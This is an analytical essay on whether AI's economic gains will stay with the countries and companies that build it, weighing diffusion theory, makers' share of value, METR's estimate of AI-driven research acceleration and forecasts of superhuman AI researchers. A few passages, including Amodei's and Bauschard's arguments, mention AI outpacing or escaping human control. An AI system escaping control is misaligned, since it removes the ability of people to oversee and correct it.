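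Teece thinks EMI could probably have found a partner with the right skills, such as the German company Siemens. EMI was also unlucky, because in 1977 the US government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment, which sharply reduced the market. Even so, American companies made most of the profits from a British invention. Teece suggests that the ability to innovate may be the last advantage a declining economy loses, which would make a country's record of invention a poor warning of decline.

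### Why general-purpose technologies pay their makers least

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argues that pioneers have the most trouble keeping the gains from general-purpose technologies and from narrower inventions that many industries build on, because no single company can own all the complementary assets these technologies need. The British glassmaker Pilkington introduced the float process in 1959, and by 1974 the process had cut the cost of making glass by about 75 per cent compared with the older plate-glass method. Pilkington had strong patents but could not supply the whole world alone. It licensed the process to other manufacturers for 6 per cent of their revenue, so most of the benefit went to them and their customers.

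The inventor may also not know what the technology will be worth, or may face legal limits on exploiting it. AT&T, the American telephone company whose laboratory invented the transistor, was heavily regulated, and it licensed the invention almost for free. The company bought a lot of telephone equipment and seems to have expected that competition among licensees would make that equipment cheaper. This reasoning did not account for the transistor's value outside telephones.

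Inventors also have trouble bargaining. Most of these inventions are components or processes that the maker has to sell or license to other businesses. An inventor who could enter a customer's industry can demand a high price, but nobody can credibly threaten to enter a dozen industries at once. So the more widely useful an invention is, the smaller its maker's share is likely to be.

This supports diffusion theory, because the makers of the technologies that matter most to a whole economy tend to keep the smallest share of the gains. But there are exceptions. Intel invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later. Teece also expects profits to go to whoever controls a bottleneck, a scarce asset that everyone else needs, and sometimes the technology's maker controls it.

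### An illustration with two countries

The following example is invented, but it shows how much depends on the makers' share. Suppose a new technology adds an amount V to the world's income. Its makers, who are all in country A, keep a share p of V. Users receive the rest in proportion to how much they use the technology. Country A accounts for a share a of the world's use, and country B for a share b. Then:

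gain of A = pV + a(1 − p)V

gain of B = b(1 − p)V

B gains more than A when b − a is greater than p ÷ (1 − p).

| Makers' share (p) | Lead in use that B needs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 43 |
| 50% | 100 |

If makers keep 2.2 per cent of the value (p), as in Nordhaus's estimate, B comes out ahead with 23 per cent of the world's use when A has 20 per cent. If p is 30 per cent, B might need 60 per cent of use while A has less than 17 per cent. If p reaches 50 per cent, B cannot come out ahead, whatever its share of use. Much of the dispute between leading-sector theory and diffusion theory is therefore over the size of p.

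In reality, both the United States and China make AI. If B's companies earned a fifth of the makers' profits, the lead B needs when p is 30 per cent would fall from 43 points to 26. The total, V, depends on p, because high prices discourage use. The example also compares the countries' total gains, which favours the country with more people. China already has more than twice as many AI users as the United States, though it may not use AI as intensively.

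Ding himself has written about technologies in which an early lead lasts. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) contrasts railroads and electricity, whose benefits spread well beyond the companies that built them, with aircraft engines, where high research costs and the need for long experience keep newcomers out. It puts computer chips in a third group, where a few suppliers could cut off everyone else. AI shares something with all three groups, since its methods spread easily but its best chips are very hard to make.

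### How much AI's makers keep

For individual users, the makers' share looks small. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment, which was set at random for each person between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what people pay.

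By comparison, the main AI companies' revenue from consumers was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. Even if all of it had come from Americans, the companies would have received less than 8 per cent of the combined total. Collis made a similar calculation for 2024 and put the users' share at about 93 per cent. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that a later survey raised the estimate of users' benefits to $183 billion for July 2026, although the average user valued the tools slightly less than in March.

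The total depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. The offers were also hypothetical, and people may answer differently for real money.

More importantly, these revenue figures leave out sales to businesses. Sacra, a research firm, reports that about 11,900 large customers paid Anthropic $26.1 billion in the year to September 2026, nearly twice the estimated consumer revenue of the main AI companies in 2025. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that the US AI sector earned perhaps $100 billion from services in 2025. The makers' share of the whole market could therefore be well above 8 per cent. A proper estimate must also include what businesses gain beyond the price they pay, which the consumer surveys do not measure.

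Despite its revenue, Anthropic has so far kept nothing by Nordhaus's definition, which counts only profits above a normal return. Fortune (2026) cited a report that Anthropic would have revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The projected profit was $559 million, about 5 per cent of revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

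Investors evidently expect this to change. Fortune calculates that at the usual ratio of share prices to profits, a company worth $2 trillion would need to earn $59 billion to $79 billion a year. Whether AI developers can earn that much depends largely on competition, and they currently face plenty of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of rival chatbots valued AI, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

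Prices are also falling very quickly. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, a summary of a working paper, reports that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while its quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. These growth rates imply that the same output cost almost 90 per cent less each year. Prices should fall steeply if competition passes lower costs on to users.

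The evidence for a high makers' share comes mostly from the companies that supply computing power. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* compares about $30 billion of generative AI revenue with $81.6 billion paid to Nvidia for chips. Other chip designers received another $15 billion. Nvidia and these designers paid TSMC about $22 billion for manufacturing, so they probably kept a large margin even after the cost of memory. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that suppliers have the stronger position. The ratio of its revenue to its computing costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

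Most of the money for chips has come from investors and the profits of older businesses rather than from people who use AI. If AI companies never earn that money back, the chipmakers will have profited from construction, much as railroad promoters did. On present evidence, the developers' share of AI's value looks low and the chip suppliers' share could be high. Some of the suppliers' profit goes to Taiwan and South Korea, which the two-country example also has to take into account.

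### Recognising a general-purpose technology in advance

A low makers' share would make diffusion theory more plausible, but governments could use the theory only if they knew which technologies to spread. In Drezner and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in retrospect. Unless people can identify general-purpose technologies early, he argues, separating them from leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly want Ding to specify in advance which kinds of training and which links between universities and industry will work. Otherwise a scholar can call any successful country's institutions good after the fact.

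Ding replies that researchers can identify likely general-purpose technologies before their full effects appear, and cites the economist Sergio Petralia. Petralia (2020), in *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, uses patents to measure the three features in the usual definition:

- For continual improvement, Petralia measures how fast the number of patents in a technology is growing.
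- For range of uses, a program searches all other patents for the technology's characteristic vocabulary.
- For complementarity, Petralia counts how often patents combine the technology with others.

Petralia evaluated the measures on electrical technology in the early 20th century and on computers and communications. This check is useful but easy, because these technologies were already known to have succeeded. A harder test would look for technologies that scored well at the time and then disappointed. This test is possible because Petralia (2020), in *GPT Indicators*, published yearly scores for every class of US patent from 1920 onwards.

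Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, came closer to a forecast. They note that most earlier methods need at least a decade of hindsight, so they used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. They ranked 21 emerging technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing, by how many industries were hiring people to use them and how much of that hiring was for research. Machine learning and related data skills came at or near the top. The rankings agreed well with Petralia's measures and helped to predict how those measures would change. But Goldfarb and colleagues accept that the ranking has no clear cut-off and that there is no agreed list of general-purpose technologies to check it against.

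Even deciding which patents count as AI is difficult. In *Measuring artificial intelligence*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025) applied four existing definitions to US patents from 1990 to 2019. The narrowest covered 54,000 patents and the broadest 595,000, and only 1.4 per cent of the combined total met all four. Yet the patents covered by each definition fitted the description of a general-purpose technology. Either AI is a general-purpose technology however it is defined, or the test for one is too easy to pass.

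Ding's case is reasonably strong for AI, but his answer about institutions is weaker. He says that their form has changed, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees, but that their function is still to give many engineers the right skills. That is a fair description of the past, but a government can't tell from it which institution will perform that function next time.

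### The missing politics

Drezner also criticizes the theory for leaving out politics. New technology creates winners and losers, and the losers may resist it. The benefits can also take decades to appear, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes block a technology on purpose, citing the attempt by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy. They also think Ding pays too little attention to countries' dependence on foreign suppliers and standards, a serious omission for AI because so few companies make its chips.

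Ding largely accepts that these subjects need more work, and he suggests one political explanation. Support for a leading industry brings large benefits to a few companies, so they have more reason to lobby than the many people who each gain a little from policies that help a technology spread. This may be why governments so often favour those companies. Ding also suggests that decentralised countries may be quicker to teach the skills that a new technology needs.

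Ding is less sympathetic to the complaint that politicians can't plan decades ahead. He points to the workforce programmes in America's 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as long-term investments in skills, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. This advice is sensible, but it depends on his judgement that engineers matter more than keeping discoveries secret.

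### Too few cases

The most basic weakness of Ding's theory, and one that no reply can remove, is that its main historical evidence is only three cases: Britain's rise, America's rise and Japan's failure to overtake the United States. Germany could be counted as a fourth, but its rivalry with the United States belongs to the same period as America's rise and involves many of the same technologies. If each of the three cases had an even chance of fitting the theory by luck, all three would fit one time in eight. Even that figure is generous to the theory, because Ding knew how each case ended before he developed it.

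Each country also differed from its rivals in many ways at once. America's engineers, natural resources and market size all favoured the same outcome, and a single example cannot easily rule out David Kang's objection that Japan was too small. The cases are not independent either, since American manufacturers learned from British ones and Japan learned from both.

A scholar could also reach a different verdict on the same history by choosing different technologies from Ding's, though Ding gives reasons for his choices. Teece's 2018 article reproduces a list of "clear and dramatic" general-purpose technologies by the economists Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw. The list includes motor vehicles, which Ding counts only as a leading sector, and leaves out machine tools, on which his account of America's rise depends.

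Comparisons within countries, such as the studies of English and American counties, help with part of this problem because they have far more observations. But they cannot test whether wider use of a technology makes one great power overtake another, since counties do not compete to be the leading power.

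## Whether AI will follow the earlier pattern

People had to improve every technology described so far, and others had to learn to use it. AI may soon do much of this work itself. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading, and the leading country could keep gains that the pioneers of steam and railways did not keep.

### The argument for a decisive lead

There are three arguments that AI will not follow the earlier pattern. First, if AI can do the work of AI researchers, the company with the best model will improve its next model fastest, and its lead will compound. Second, AI may spread much faster than electricity did, because employers who replace workers with AI don't have to wait for schools to train people to use it. Third, people use a closed model over the internet, so its maker can keep the best version for itself, an option Boulton and Watt lost whenever they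 sold an engine.

Dario Amodei is the most prominent source for the claim about research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to control AI, and wants companies to slow down. He would first put outside evaluators inside each company, then seek common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

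However, Amodei thinks American companies can safely slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. His argument is about safety and military power, but a country could have a decisive military lead without its workers or customers getting richer. He also runs one of the companies whose progress he describes, so outside evidence matters a good deal.

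### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

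METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 times the old pace, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors, and METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

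Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 per cent. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training does not explain the acceleration, but researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

A company whose researchers get more done with AI has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. If labour and computing both double, progress doubles too, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. As a rough check, 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent is 44 per cent, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

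This would make a lead less likely to compound by itself, because the leader would have to keep buying chips. But it would also put China at a disadvantage. If the formula held for whole countries, a country with equally good researchers but a seventh of the leader's computing power would make software progress only about 42 per cent as fast through its own efforts. Chinese developers have kept up much better than that, so either copying helps them a great deal or computing power matters less than the formula implies.

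### Forecasts for 2027, and for 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has drawn the boldest conclusions from METR's work. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

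Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and they extend recent trends in several ways. A straight-line projection of the recent pace gives a date between July and September 2027 for a superhuman researcher. A projection based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

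These results support one another less than they seem to, because METR's report influenced the forecast more than any other single factor. The full model has also performed poorly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November, and Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it was wrong.

The group made the opposite error on general progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised this to about 75 per cent.

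Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project mainly about the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which better AI keeps finding much more efficient ways to use the same chips and data, and makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

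Erdil's forecast, though cautious compared with others, still gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Nobody in the 1880s had reason to give electricity a similar chance of doing so.

### Technologies that helped to make themselves

Earlier technologies also improved their own production. Workshops used machine tools to cut parts for more accurate machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design chips for faster computers. This kind of feedback was not enough to make the pioneers' leads permanent.

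Countries that took an early lead in machine tools and computer chips mostly did not keep pulling ahead of their rivals. Britain did pull further ahead of France between 1815 and 1840, when its machine tools were improving quickly, but American manufacturers gained more from machine tools later in the century, even though British tools were still of higher quality. American companies invented both the transistor and the microprocessor, yet Japanese firms took three-quarters of the world market for memory chips, and a Taiwanese company now makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

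In all these cases, machines sped up some steps and people did the rest. Engineers could move to another country or learn from a competitor's product, and the speed at which people worked limited how quickly one improvement could lead to the next. AI would be different if it took over every step. The history of machine tools is therefore evidence against the idea that partial automation makes a lead permanent, but it provides little evidence about full automation.

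The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the human step will disappear soon. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the main statement of the opposing view. They use "normal" to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeated that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

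In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan gives his reasons in a reply to a chart from Anthropic that shows how much of the company's research AI can do. The chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. He argues that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, but people will still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to define. Automating tasks is therefore different from automating the whole process, and even an automated process may not produce faster progress. He notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most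 measures.

METR's estimate is a problem for part of this argument because it measures how quickly the models improve, not how many tasks AI performs. If the estimate is roughly right, automation at Anthropic has already sped up progress. But Narayanan could still be right that people will limit how far the acceleration goes.

### Is the gap widening?

Chinese models were still only months behind American ones in November 2026, so the American lead has not clearly grown. This is weaker evidence against compounding than it looks, because the acceleration is recent and the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

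Suppose a follower is eight months behind and the leader's pace doubles. If the follower keeps its old pace, then after a year it is 20 months behind, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If it copies well enough to stay eight months behind on the calendar, the gap between the models still soon doubles to 16 months by the same measure, even though the follower appears as close as before.

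Public comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released, so the real US lead may be larger than the published one. The METR team reviewed data on some of these unreleased models at Anthropic.

### From a better model to more output

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replied to Amodei in detail in *The Race to What?* (September 2026). He agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in models would become military domination, and he asks which abilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last.

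One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Even with a higher-scoring model, a country that wants drones must still obtain the minerals, make the components, produce the energy and train the units that will use them. Bauschard therefore wants to compare specific abilities, such as whether one side can carry out cyberattacks that the other can't detect or recover from.

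He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI might escape human control but assumes that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. A large American lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI, if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

Factories would still matter even if AI did all the mental work for free. Suppose design, planning and administration make up 40 per cent of the cost of a product, and materials, energy and manufacturing the rest. If AI reduced the first part to zero, the same money would buy only about two-thirds more of the product. To go further, AI would have to make the physical work cheaper too. Wachter and Wachter cite research in which physical work eventually limits growth from AI, although they consider the size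 of this effect highly uncertain. China, with its many factory robots and growing power supply, might be better placed to turn a good design into a large number of products.

Regulation can also delay the gains. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but doctors would still have to test each treatment on patients, and governments would have to approve it.

Bauschard's objections are strongest against the current lead. They are weaker against a lead in automated research, which might produce better robots and cheaper factories as well as better models. They also matter less for cyberattacks, which don't require factories. Bauschard accepts that AI might become powerful enough to outweigh the other factors, but questions the assumption that the United States would still control it.

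### Replacing workers instead of training them

Ding's diffusion theory depends on ordinary engineers being scarce. If AI can install software, redesign a production line and answer staff questions, it supplies some of the skills needed to adopt it.

Two earlier cases are partial precedents. American manufacturers used special-purpose machines to manage with fewer craft workers, and power looms replaced handloom weavers. But skilled people still had to build and maintain these machines, and British mechanics became more valuable as mechanisation spread.

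AI can't yet do without such people either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work as a result. He thinks it is wrong to expect a system such as GPT-6 to automate all white-collar jobs, even though he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

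Even if AI replaces trained workers, the leading country may not benefit most. Countries with few engineers would gain a great deal from a technology that can do engineers' work. If AI spread quickly, it would then help the countries behind the leader, as long as they could get the models and the computing power to run them. The leader would keep an advantage only if it restricted access or owned most of the chips.

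### Keeping the best models back

A company that withheld its best model could use it for its own research or to compete in other industries. If the model could do the work of experts in a dozen industries, the company might be able to credibly threaten to enter all of them at once, which would undermine Teece's point that an inventor can't. The company would still need factories and customers.

But withholding a model is expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, and a model that customers can't use brings in no revenue directly. It also doesn't make other American firms more productive, so the United States would give up some of the gains from diffusion to protect its lead. And a company can profitably hold back only if its competitors do the same or are far behind. Otherwise customers will buy a rival's model that is nearly as good.

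The secret may also be hard to keep. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and might be able to steal the model itself. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their secrets. Otherwise, he thinks, China could steal the most powerful model during a period of explosive progress.

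A thief would get an AI model much more easily than a French mill owner got a British machine, since copying a file takes no craft skill. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, so controlling chips is a better basis for a lasting lead than keeping models secret. Amodei (2026) seems to agree, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* supports safety talks with China but also supports keeping the export controls.

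### First use and reorganised production

People have started to use AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by March 2026 about 115 million American adults, more than two in five, were using AI chatbots. Electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of American factory horsepower almost two decades after the first power stations opened.

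That comparison is too favourable to AI, because anyone who asks a chatbot an occasional question counts as a user, while the share of horsepower measures how much work electricity did. A fairer figure for AI is the roughly 10 per cent of American firms that used it to produce goods and services in the data the White House economists cited in January 2026. AI still spread much faster than electricity did in its early years, reaching 10 per cent in about three years.

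The difference is not surprising, because most AI users already had a phone or a computer and an internet connection. Electricity needed generators, wires and motors, and personal computers had to fall in price before small firms could afford them. But AI's advantages mostly speed up first use, and do much less to speed up the kind of reorganisation that brought the large gains from electricity and computers.

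Software companies are the best early test because they have gone furthest with AI. Narayanan recalls that many people expected output to increase enormously, and software engineers to become obsolete, once AI could write nearly all the code. Many companies have since reached that point. They release software moderately faster and still need engineers, but he finds it unclear whether users are better off. He also mentions problems with code quality and burnout.

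This looks like a factory that has replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. Writing code is faster, but people still have to decide what to build and check that it works. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can gain much more. But Anthropic has excellent access to the best models, unusually skilled staff, and problems where a computer can often check the answer, so its gains are probably close to the most a firm can achieve at present.

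### What the productivity statistics show

AI has clearly affected investment but not yet productivity. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, May 2026), by the New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu, concluded that AI was absorbing resources faster than it was generating returns, and that companies had borrowed in expectation of productivity gains that had not yet materialised.

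Lenzu explains the delay with the "productivity J-curve". When a firm adopts AI, it first spends money preparing its data and reorganising its work. These costs count immediately, while the extra output comes later, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Economists used similar reasoning about computers before 1995. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because weak productivity growth would be expected both early in a great transformation and if there were no transformation.

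Strong growth is hard to interpret too. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent rise in real US GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, but that share measures spending on data centres, not productivity. Lenzu writes that an overheating economy and one whose capacity is growing can look identical in the data, often for years.

GDP also misses some of the benefits. By the survey estimate given earlier, American users' gains beyond what they pay equal about half a per cent of GDP, and almost none of that would appear in the statistics.

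Productivity figures can test some forecasts sooner than others. Acemoglu forecasts a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is far too small to detect among ordinary fluctuations. The lowest scenario in Wachter and Wachter adds 5 points by 2030, or more than one point a year. Economists noticed the acceleration of the late 1990s, which was not much larger, within a few years. If US productivity growth has not risen by about 2030, the Wachter and Wachter scenario will look wrong, but AI could still raise productivity after a delay as long as electricity's.

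### Which observations would favour each view

| | If the leader takes the gains | If AI follows the earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between American and Chinese models | Widens, in ability as well as in months | Stays at a few months or shrinks |
| Makers' share of AI's value | Rises and stays high | Stays low as competition cuts prices |
| Productivity in countries that only adopt AI | Falls further behind the leader's | Grows about as fast as the leader's, or faster |

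The gap between models is the easiest of these to follow, provided the tests are hard enough to separate them. But policy could distort this measure. Amodei now proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan thinks it would be better to regulate a fully automated research loop than computing power. If the United States adopted such limits and China did not, a shrinking gap would be weak evidence about whether a lead can compound.

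The makers' share is more informative about who gets richer. In the earlier two-country illustration, a share of 30 per cent would already make it very hard for the adopting country to come out ahead. Chip suppliers should count as makers here, but their profits need to outlast the construction boom, because a few years of high prices during a shortage would show only that companies were building quickly.

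Productivity in countries that adopt AI would be the most direct test, but it will probably take the longest to give a result. Taiwan and South Korea are poor test cases because they earn so much from selling chips and memory. Singapore is a better one because it uses Anthropic's Claude more per person than the United States does. If productivity at service firms in such a country grew about as fast as at American ones, that would be strong evidence that a country can get most of the benefit of AI without building the best models.
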